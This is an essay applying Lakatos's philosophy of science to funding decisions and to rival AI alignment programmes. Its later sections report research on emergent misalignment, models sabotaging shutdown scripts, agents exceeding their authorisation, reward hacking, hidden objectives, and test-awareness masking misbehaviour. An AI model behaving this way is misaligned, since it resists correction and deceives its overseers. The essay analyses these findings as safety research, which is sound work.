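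More recent work has tried to say what makes a theory worth pursuing before it has many successes. Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that continental drift was worth pursuing in the first half of the twentieth century, and that it was irrational for geologists to dismiss it as unworthy of further work. Geologists could still have had good grounds for not yet accepting the theory. But Šešelja and Weber knew that continental drift was later accepted, and their criterion would be more convincing if somebody also counted how many theories that later failed would have met it.

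Jamie Shaw, in *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), used Feyerabend's ideas to challenge the idea of setting criteria for what is worth pursuing. He argued that nearly any standard would have excluded something that later proved valuable. That is probably true, but funders still need standards because they can't pay for everything. In another paper, *Feyerabend's Well-Ordered Science*, Shaw combined Feyerabend's pluralism with Peirce's economics to work out how a funder might choose what to support. He was sceptical of schemes that require people to predict what research will discover.

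Evidence on grant reviewing gives some support to this scepticism. In 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues reported an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers scored 150 research proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that combined topics in unusual ways. If reviewers elsewhere do the same, a neglected programme will be hard to fund even when nobody intends to exclude it.

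Some funders have responded with lotteries. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded certain grants at random among proposals that a panel judges sound and potentially transformative. A lottery keeps reviewers' preferences from deciding among the proposals that pass, but it also ignores what the reviewers know about them. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 American medical grants and found that projects with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Lotteries therefore make most sense for a small part of a budget, where the aim is to keep unusual ideas alive, though the funder must still decide how large that part should be.

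### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

Lakatos's method of appraisal led to at least one verdict that did not last. With Lakatos's active encouragement, his student Peter Urbach wrote a paper, published in 1974, on the dispute over why groups of people differ in their average scores on intelligence tests. One programme attributed the differences mainly to heredity and the other to environment. Urbach judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival.

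In 1987 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, reported that average IQ scores had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a single generation across 14 countries. Since the later groups were largely the children and grandchildren of the earlier ones, genetic change could not explain gains of that size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this put the supposedly degenerate environmentalist programme ahead, and calls this "at least a bit embarrassing" for Lakatos's methodology.

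The finding mattered because of an argument that the psychologist Arthur Jensen had made for the hereditary view.

1. Test designers scale scores so that their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. The variance is its square, 225.
2. Suppose that genes account for 80 per cent of the variance within a group. Everything else accounts for the remaining 20 per cent, or 45, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.7 points.
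3. For environment alone to produce a gap of 15 points between two groups, their average environments would have to differ by 15 ÷ 6.7, or about 2.2 standard deviations.

Jensen thought such a large difference was implausible. But Flynn's Dutch figures showed a gain of about 20 points between 1952 and 1982, which by the same calculation requires a difference of about three standard deviations. Jensen's argument failed because the variation within a group at one time doesn't limit how much the whole group's environment can change. Plants grown from the same mixed seed may differ from each other mostly for genetic reasons, but they can still all grow taller in a better field.

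Flynn's result removed an important reason for thinking that environment could not cause an IQ gap between groups living at the same time, though it doesn't reveal the cause of any particular gap. In 2006, William Dickens and Flynn added more direct evidence, reporting that the gap between black and white Americans had narrowed by four to seven points in thirty years, although Jensen disputed their analysis.

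The reversal is less clear than it looks, even by Lakatos's own standard. Supporters of the environmental programme had not predicted the gains, and Flynn first took them as evidence that the tests don't measure intelligence directly. The gains counted heavily against the rival programme's reasoning, but they didn't show that the environmental programme had a good plan for making discoveries.

Some of the relevant evidence was also old by the time Urbach wrote. Read Tuddenham had reported in 1948 that American soldiers in the Second World War scored far higher than those in the First. On the other side, Leon Kamin pointed out in 1974 that Cyril Burt's studies of separated twins, which supported high heritability, gave exactly the same correlation, 0.771, as the number of pairs grew from 21 to 53, which is extremely unlikely with real data. A programme's record of successes and failures therefore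 depends on which results people consider relevant and on whether those results are sound.

The decision also depends on how the judge describes each programme. Leslie Allan, in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal* (2016), notes that scholars can identify a hard core only with hindsight, as Lakatos admitted, and have no clear rules against choosing whatever suits their argument. In a live dispute, a judge can discredit a programme by defining its core so broadly that every response to a difficulty looks like an excuse, or protect it by defining the core so narrowly that nothing threatens it.

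Urbach's verdict is therefore best read as a summary of the record at the time, as he saw it. It was a poor forecast, and using it to withhold money from environmental research would have been a mistake. This doesn't show that most such verdicts are wrong, because philosophers remember this one for its failure. Finding the error rate would require collecting many appraisals of live disputes and checking each one decades later.

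### Rules worth keeping

Several rules are still useful to people who must decide before the outcome is known, though each has failed or would fail in some cases.

- **Keep a dated public record of each side's predictions and results.** This makes it harder to disguise a failure, but such a record would not have helped Urbach much unless somebody had included the rising test scores.
- **Check whether the winner explains what the loser got right.** Strutt's calculation showed that Prout's opponents had not done so. It gave chemists a reason to keep the idea in mind but no hint of how to make progress with it.
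- **Judge a young programme as if its powerful rival did not exist.** Lakatos proposed this to protect new ideas that are progressing but have not caught up. It would not have protected Prout's programme after 1860, which was making little progress by any comparison.
- **Stop relying on a theory before you stop working on it.** This lets research continue after the evidence turns against a theory. In medicine the two can't always be separated, because patients in a trial take the drug, and semagacestat left some of them worse off.
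- **Reduce support gradually, and go on paying for cheap tests.** This limits the harm from a mistaken verdict, but a programme that needs a large team or an expensive instrument may collapse at the first cut. The funder then has to choose between paying for all of it and closing it.

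## Are the main approaches to AI alignment rivals in this sense?

People who work on AI alignment have to choose between approaches before anyone can test those approaches on the systems they worry about most. They want AI systems to pursue the aims that developers and users intend, but developers don't write those aims into a language model as lines of a program. They first train a large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pre-training). They then adjust the numbers further with a much smaller set of example answers (fine-tuning), or by rewarding answers that score well (reinforcement learning). This shapes how the model behaves in training, but it may behave differently in situations that training did not cover, and nobody can reliably work out its aims from the numbers.

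Lakatos's terms fit three of the main approaches reasonably well. Supporters of these approaches don't usually use those terms, and someone else might draw the line between hard core and protective belt differently.

### Theory first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect training to give AI systems goals that nobody intended. They argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* sets out a similar argument, in roughly these steps.

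1. Developers grow AI systems through training, without understanding the machinery that results.
2. Training favours any goal that leads to good behaviour during training, so the system tends to end up with a rough stand-in for the intended goal.
3. A system that can complete long, difficult tasks has to keep pursuing an outcome when something gets in the way. People who try to correct it or switch it off are in the way.
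4. If the system is much smarter than people, they may not survive their first serious mistake, so they can't learn by trial and error.

MIRI compares the second step to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want things like sweet and fatty food. This taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

The hard core of this programme is that training produces unintended goals and that a sufficiently capable system will pursue them against people's wishes. Supporters can change their minds about when such systems will arrive, or why present chatbots mostly behave well, without giving up this core. They plan to understand goals and agency in theory before anyone builds a very capable system, and to look for the point at which each proposed safety plan would fail. After two decades of technical work, MIRI thinks the field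 is nowhere near a solution and wants governments to halt development.

### Improving models step by step

The large AI companies mostly try to improve the models they have. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a central challenge as finding concrete technical work that people can do today to prevent future catastrophes. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety work every year, estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on improving existing models' behaviour. It lists OpenAI as having no public alignment agenda, so the programme's assumptions have to be inferred partly from what the companies do.

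The hard core seems to be that developers can find and fix problems in current models, and that what they learn will carry over to the next ones. Arb Research lists several assumptions that would support this: capabilities grow fairly smoothly, models learn roughly human concepts, deceiving one's trainers at the first attempt is hard, and training a model to do what people want also discourages what they don't want. The particular training methods are in the protective belt, so when one fails, researchers replace it and continue. Their plan of work is to produce a failure in a current model, study it, fix it and check the next model.

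Several companies also work on AI control, in which researchers assume that a model is trying to evade its safeguards and study how people could still get useful work from it.

### Guarantees, or no agent at all

Other researchers want to rely less on how a trained model behaves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed combining a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI will affect, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier would check a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification, or at least put a limit on the probability that they don't. The programme's hard core is the claim that tests of behaviour can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. Supporters can revise how detailed the world model needs to be and how strong a guarantee to ask for.

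In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the guaranteed-safety proposal, put forward a related one with other colleagues. His "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate the probability of different answers, but would have no goals of its own. Developers could also use it to check another system, blocking any action whose estimated chance of harm was too high. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that took ten million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, would cause about ten serious harms on average. Unlike the guaranteed-safety proposal, Scientist AI depends on the claim that a system can be highly capable without being an agent.

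### Where they contradict each other

MIRI and Bengio disagree about whether a highly capable AI can lack goals. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long period "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior", and that a superintelligent system will very probably have goals. Bengio can reply that explaining the world is different from carrying out plans in it. If MIRI is right, Bengio's Scientist AI would either become an agent as it improved or remain too weak to do its job.

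MIRI and the companies disagree about whether success with weaker systems is evidence about much stronger ones. Bengio's approach has some of the same difficulty, because developers would also have to train his system and trust it to stay honest on questions nobody could check.

Much of the work is compatible, though. A company could fine-tune its model, put a separate checking system in front of it and pay mathematicians to study agency. This would be like Kitcher's community of chemists, which divides its work between theories in case one fails. The exception is MIRI's policy, because governments can't halt the development of more capable systems while companies continue it.

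More than one approach can use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Companies use it to look for signs of deception, and supporters of formal guarantees could use it to check what a network has learned about the world. MIRI grants that interpretability has made some progress, but doubts that even good tools would be enough. It argues that the machinery that makes a superintelligent system work is also what could make it dangerous, so developers would have no separate "badness" circuits to monitor.

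The approaches are also hard to compare because many plans are vague. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposal for making AI submissive has too little detail to criticise properly. The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to their own programme. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, but is much less definite about what a researcher should see in the models of the next two years.

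### Is the field "pre-paradigmatic"?

Alignment writers usually discuss these disagreements in Kuhn's terms and seem to mention Lakatos much less. They often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". In *Pre-paradigmatic*, a group that studies the theory of agents defines this as having no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. The group therefore describes many of its own research problems as finding definitions.

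*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* objects to the label because people may take it to mean sitting around confused for years, and so dismiss the work. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare alignment to alchemy. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they write that early submarines often flooded or exploded and that engineers learned from these failures. They think people can't safely learn about superintelligence in the same way.

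*Disagreements about Alignment* argues that the field may not resolve its disagreements as other sciences do, because they concern systems that nobody can yet experiment on. At the extremes, one researcher may believe that aligning weaker systems shows how to align stronger ones, and another that success with weaker systems is no evidence at all. The essay recommends that researchers state their assumptions, look for flaws in each other's frameworks and invent new ones. It doesn't recommend that everyone work in the same direction.

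The essay makes ordinary science look too easy by suggesting that scientists needn't examine a framework's assumptions as long as its predictions succeed. When Mercury's orbit didn't match predictions, astronomers had to work out which assumption was wrong, and supporters of both theories of consciousness are still arguing about their assumptions. But the essay is right about the more basic problem, because astronomers could at least observe Mercury.

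No theory of how to align very capable systems has a record of successful predictions, so Kuhn's advice for immature sciences, constant criticism and fresh starts, presumably applies to alignment.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

The approaches can still be tested to some extent on present models. One question that matters to all of them is how training a model on one kind of behaviour affects its other behaviour. In February 2025 Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the non-profit Truthful AI and several colleagues reported a strange result that they called emergent misalignment.

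Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the researchers found it. They had fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. To test whether a model could describe what it had learned, they asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, and it answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, which led them to ask it about other subjects.

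On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and on a larger set 5.9 per cent of the time. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and one suggested poisoning an unwanted husband by putting antifreeze in muffins. The original GPT-4o almost never gave answers like these.

Control experiments, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On Emergent Misalignment*, narrowed down the cause.

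| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code that the user wants for a security class | No |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |
| Lists of numbers such as 666 and 911 | Some |

The security class is the most informative case because the answers still contain insecure code, but the user asked for it. So the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. The result for numbers is less certain. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a follow-up on one of the open models, found no effect from the numbers.

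Other groups soon extended the main finding. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, and got malicious answers about 40 per cent of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though it only scores a model's answers and gives it no bad examples to copy.

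More realistic training had weaker effects in OpenAI's experiments. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later reported that learning to cheat can also lead to broad misalignment.

### Competing explanations

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposed early on that fine-tuning had removed the insecure-code model's learned good behaviour, returning it to something more like an older program that just continues text. Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea using a version of GPT-4o without training to refuse harmful requests. It didn't show general misalignment until they fine-tuned it on wrong advice. This counts against the simplest form of the proposal, though that version had still been trained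 as a helpful assistant.

Wang and colleagues proposed instead that a model learns about many kinds of character, or persona, during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the villainous ones. They looked for these personas with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into patterns people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million patterns, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, then artificially strengthened each one. Ten of them strongly affected misalignment. Strengthening the one they called the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment.

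The persona explanation came after the discovery, but it has since led to further findings, which is a good sign by Lakatos's standard. If the patterns come from pre-training, they should exist before anyone trains a model to misbehave, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that they do. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

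Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that misalignment spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data. To test this, they measured how close 822 questions were to the training data inside the model before any harmful fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data (−1 would mean that distance ranked the answers perfectly). They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so single answers are probably harder to predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict its later scores.

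Li and colleagues then rewrote the training data in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code. This kept the content the same but cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. They also tested an earlier claim by the Imperial College group that misalignment has much the same direction inside a model whatever data caused it. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even made it more misaligned.

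These results count strongly against the idea that every misaligned model has switched to the same villain. They count less strongly against a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens several villainous patterns and the data determine which questions trigger them. Li and colleagues showed that models told to act as villains don't follow the distance rule, but fine-tuning could draw on the same patterns as an instruction without having the same effect.

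Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports that fine-tuning on data about unusual tastes, with no malicious content, produced some misaligned answers. The rate was 5.88 per cent of coherent answers (54 of 918) with one dataset and 4.52 per cent with another. Other researchers had reported similar rates after training on insecure code, but they used different models, so the comparison is loose. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

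All these groups do experiments on trained models, so the rivalry that most resembles what Lakatos described is within the empirical approach, where two explanations predict different results for the same experiment. The disagreement between MIRI and the companies is less definite.

### Who expected it?

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers generally rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This matters because many people said afterwards that the result was obvious.

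Yudkowsky wrote, "I wouldn't have called this outcome", and thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that training on bad code would make a model behave badly in general only if the model had connected good code with good behaviour. If so, developers may be able to push current methods further before they fail. But he didn't expect the connection to last in a superintelligent system, so the result didn't change his prediction of the eventual outcome. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind took it as bad news, because he already believed that good behaviour spreads and hadn't expected bad behaviour to spread in such an odd way.

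The result fits MIRI's claim that people don't get what they train for. But MIRI's theory didn't imply it, and the opposite result would have fitted too. If training on insecure code had affected nothing else, MIRI could have said that training only changes a model's surface behaviour. The companies' approach has the same weakness. It relies on training for some good behaviour to encourage more of it, so its supporters might have expected training for bad behaviour to encourage more bad behaviour, but they don't seem to have said so beforehand. The proposals for formal guarantees imply nothing about the result, although their supporters can reasonably cite it as a reason not to rely on trained behaviour.

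The closest thing to an advance prediction came from outside all three. In 2023 Cleo Nardo described the "Waluigi effect", named after a video-game villain, in which training a chatbot to have a good quality makes it easier to bring out the opposite one. The idea is similar, but it gave researchers no particular reason to look at insecure code.

Emergent misalignment was about as unexpected on MIRI's theory as on the companies', so it doesn't favour either by much. Later work may count against MIRI, because the "toxic persona" it found looks rather like the kind of separate badness that MIRI says developers won't find. MIRI can answer that its claim is about superintelligence, which GPT-4o is far from. That reply is consistent with its argument but postpones the test.

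The companies' approach has had some practical success. The security-class experiment suggested that a model learns less from bad behaviour that somebody has asked for. Researchers have since reported that requesting mild misbehaviour during training, a method they call inoculation prompting, can keep it from spreading. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem, so that bad answers still appear when certain contexts trigger them. This looks like a simple example of what MIRI had argued, that training against dangerous thoughts can merely hide them.

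### Agents that exceed their instructions

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things that their operators had not authorised. Each approach can readily explain these incidents. According to MIRI's theory, a capable system treats a restriction as an obstacle to its goal, and such incidents should get worse as capabilities grow. Someone who favours step-by-step improvement would say that training rewarded finishing the task too much and respecting limits too little, which developers can correct. Bengio's proposal suggests that nobody should have let an agent act without an independent check on each action.

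These explanations can all be true of the same incident, so the incidents alone are weak evidence for any of them. Testing whether a correction that works on one model still works on a more capable one would be more informative. The companies' approach depends on corrections usually continuing to work, while MIRI expects them to stop working at some point but doesn't say when.

Researchers can also rerun an experiment under changed conditions. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. This looked like the resistance to shutdown that MIRI had predicted. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told models plainly that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, and the models complied, which suggests that the original instructions were unclear. Palisade later reported that some models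 still interfered when told not to, so unclear instructions can't explain every case.

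## How should competing alignment approaches be judged and funded?

Alignment research using sparse autoencoders has been running long enough for funders to check its record. OpenAI's researchers used these tools to find the "toxic persona", and the research belongs mainly to the companies' step-by-step approach.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents a piece of text at each layer as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers, and represents each concept as a pattern across the whole list. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

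A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these patterns. Leaving out some constants, it works like this.

1. From the activations x, the SAE calculates strengths f₁, f₂, … for a large number of possible features, and sets any negative strength to zero.
2. Each feature has a fixed pattern, d₁, d₂ and so on. The SAE multiplies each pattern by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximation, x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
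3. Training makes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The squared term is the error in the approximation. The rest is a penalty on active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active.

Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They don't have to choose which concepts to look for in advance, so the method can find unexpected ones.

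In October 2023 Anthropic reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had extracted many interpretable features from a small one-layer model. The company later did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with up to 34 million features. Some of these features responded to deception or power-seeking, according to feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026). In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced an SAE design that approximated model activations better with the same number of active features.

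In Lakatos's terms, the hard core was the claim that models represent concepts as patterns of this kind and that SAEs can find them. The protective belt included the SAE's design, size and training data.

### Google DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, without knowing how much that mattered. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether SAEs could do a useful job better than simpler methods.

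The team built detectors to identify users who want to cause harm, including those who use a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals. It trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team expected detectors built from a few SAE features to do better on new kinds of prompt, because they would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

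| Detector | Prompts like the training ones | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Poor | Poor |
| About 20 SAE features | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on new prompts when it was given the SAE's approximation instead of the original activations, which suggests that SAEs discard some of the relevant information. The SAEs' one success was helping the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

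Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans, but other groups had also been disappointed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. They describe in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* how improvements kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

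The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. But the team kept SAEs as a tool and didn't tell everyone else to stop working on them. This is roughly the separation between appraisal and advice that Lakatos wanted.

In December 2025 the team set out its new policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wanted researchers to check their progress on measurable tasks and to try the simplest methods first. Its main example came from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour because the model often recognised that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests, about 8 per cent of the model's behaviour in the tests was misaligned. They got the best pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs didn't produce a better one.

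### Progressive or degenerating?

The case for calling SAE research degenerating starts with DeepMind's failed prediction about new prompts, which followed naturally from the idea that SAEs find the concepts a model really uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) then built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. Supporters who now say SAEs are useful mainly for exploring a model are claiming less than before, as Eccles did when he restricted his electrical hypothesis to the spinal cord.

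The usual scores were also misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in some models up to 99.9 per cent of the variation in activations lies along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that gets this direction right and misses a third of everything else would still score 99.97 per cent for variation explained. SAEs trained on the same model also build this direction from different features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no match in another.

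But Delisle and Tan also found a remedy, which was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in a second SAE rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Substituting the SAE's approximation for the real activations also did up to 44 per cent less damage to the model's performance. This result is part of the case for calling the work progressive, because the remedy changed the protective belt and could have failed.

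SAEs have also beaten the alternatives on at least one new task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches mathematical statements written in different formal languages by comparing their SAE features, giving rare features more weight. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, this method beat every other method at every layer and SAE size tried. Features from a random dictionary did worse than ordinary activations, so the learned features mattered. But without the extra weight on rare features, SAEs did worse than ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons.

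Anthropic has kept using SAEs. It tried SAE features as a practical tool when assessing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, it also used features linked to deception and cheating to monitor samples of the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new "turn-averaged" version of the method. This continued use shows that researchers find SAEs worth using, but it doesn't show that other tools would have done worse.

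The verdict on SAEs depends on which claim people put in the hard core. SAEs have a poor record of recovering a model's true concepts, and Delisle and Tan's remedy does little to change that, because features can be stable without being the right ones. SAEs are doing fairly well as a way to discover things nobody was looking for. Rajamanoharan and colleagues already described them as a technique for discovery in 2024, so that claim wasn't just made up to excuse the failures. A funder could reasonably pay for discovery work and for cheap attempts to fix known faults, and stop funding work that only improves approximation scores.

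### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can compare methods more fairly if they know the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their supposed flaws. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes odd behaviour this produced in a later version of the exercise, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

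Four teams investigated the 2025 model without knowing what its objective was.

| Teams | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's internal numbers and its training data | All three found the objective |
| One | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams used several techniques, including SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, so the result is better evidence about access than about any one method. However, only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed for other reasons. To compare methods, researchers would have to give similar teams the same access but different tools, and repeat the game many times.

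Using AI agents makes this kind of test cheaper. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similar task to test a rival to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In their method, one copy of a model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with the alternatives, and could succeed without the training data, which earlier agents had needed.

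The descriptions can get details wrong, such as by naming a king whom the text never mentions. But they helped Anthropic work out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had inferred that the user might really be a Russian speaker, and researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

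Kantamneni had earlier led the study that found simple methods could match SAEs. Within about a year of the disappointment over SAEs, some of the same people had produced a rival method, and both can now be tested on the same game. Alignment researchers could use more contests like this, though a planted objective may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

### Where the comparison with science breaks down

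Alignment researchers may have only a few years before AI systems become dangerous, whereas scientists could take eighty years over Brownian motion without much harm. The DeepMind team says it favours work that can produce useful results within two to five years, because it takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI in that time.

A deadline makes it more important to try approaches at the same time. Suppose testing an approach takes five years, however many people work on it. In twenty years a field can test four approaches one after another, but with a six-year deadline it can test only one unless it runs them in parallel. However, a deadline also weakens the case for a rival approach that needs decades to mature, as the kinetic theory did.

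A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how a great breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin restricted to plans that would work within ten years. This is a good reason to support some open-ended theory, but mainly for people who expect the deadline for solving alignment to be distant or think governments can postpone it. MIRI wants a halt to AI development partly to give such research more time.

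The decisive failure may also leave no chance to learn from it and try again, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. A rival approach would then have to help before the failure, by revealing a problem that the leading approach would miss. This strengthens the case for pursuing several approaches if they rest on different assumptions.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten studies that all suggest a new system is safe but share an assumption that may be false. Suppose the system is dangerous and each study has a 30 per cent chance of missing this.

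| How the ten studies relate to each other | Chance that all ten miss the danger |
|---|---|
| Independent | About 6 in a million |
| All share one assumption with a 5% chance of being false | Just over 5% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own such assumption | About 0.3% |

In the table, a false assumption makes every study that relies on it miss the danger, and the two groups' assumptions are independent. The figures are invented, but they show why a second approach can be worth more than many additional studies of the same kind.

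Success on today's models may not carry over to later ones, so a good record now is weaker evidence than it would be in astronomy, where the laws of planetary motion stay the same. This strengthens the case for keeping approaches that now look less successful. Louis and Dubova note that funding agencies increasingly favour proposals with a record of results, which is a doubtful policy where apparent success can differ from actual success. The same uncertainty makes it harder to decide which of the less successful approaches to fund, since supporters of any of them can claim that its success will come later.

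Supporters of measurable tasks accept part of this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching only models that openly admit they are about to lie. It proposes to keep checking whether a task still represents the real goal, and to change the task if it doesn't. That seems better than judging approaches without any tests, though it can't resolve MIRI's doubts about evidence from weak models.

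A few laboratories also choose much of the work, because they employ many of the researchers and some experiments need models that only they have. If one company's managers lose interest in an approach, dozens of people may leave it at once, and others may follow. This strengthens the case for independent funders who support different work, because the companies' choices will tend to resemble each other. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for research that might show they should stop. But a large laboratory can move a whole group into a neglected approach, which Kitcher thought could be useful when a few people alone would achieve little.

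### Research by AI agents

AI agents could soon do much of the research themselves, and their choices may then matter more than the managers'. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how well this goes depends on how easily people can evaluate the results. He distinguishes three kinds of work:

- In "number-go-up" work, researchers try to improve a clear score, such as how rarely a model cheats.
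- Empirical research resembles ordinary science. Researchers have to interpret experiments, but each interpretation usually makes further predictions that somebody can test.
- Conceptual research includes theories of agency and overall safety plans for systems that don't exist yet. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and they often go on disagreeing.

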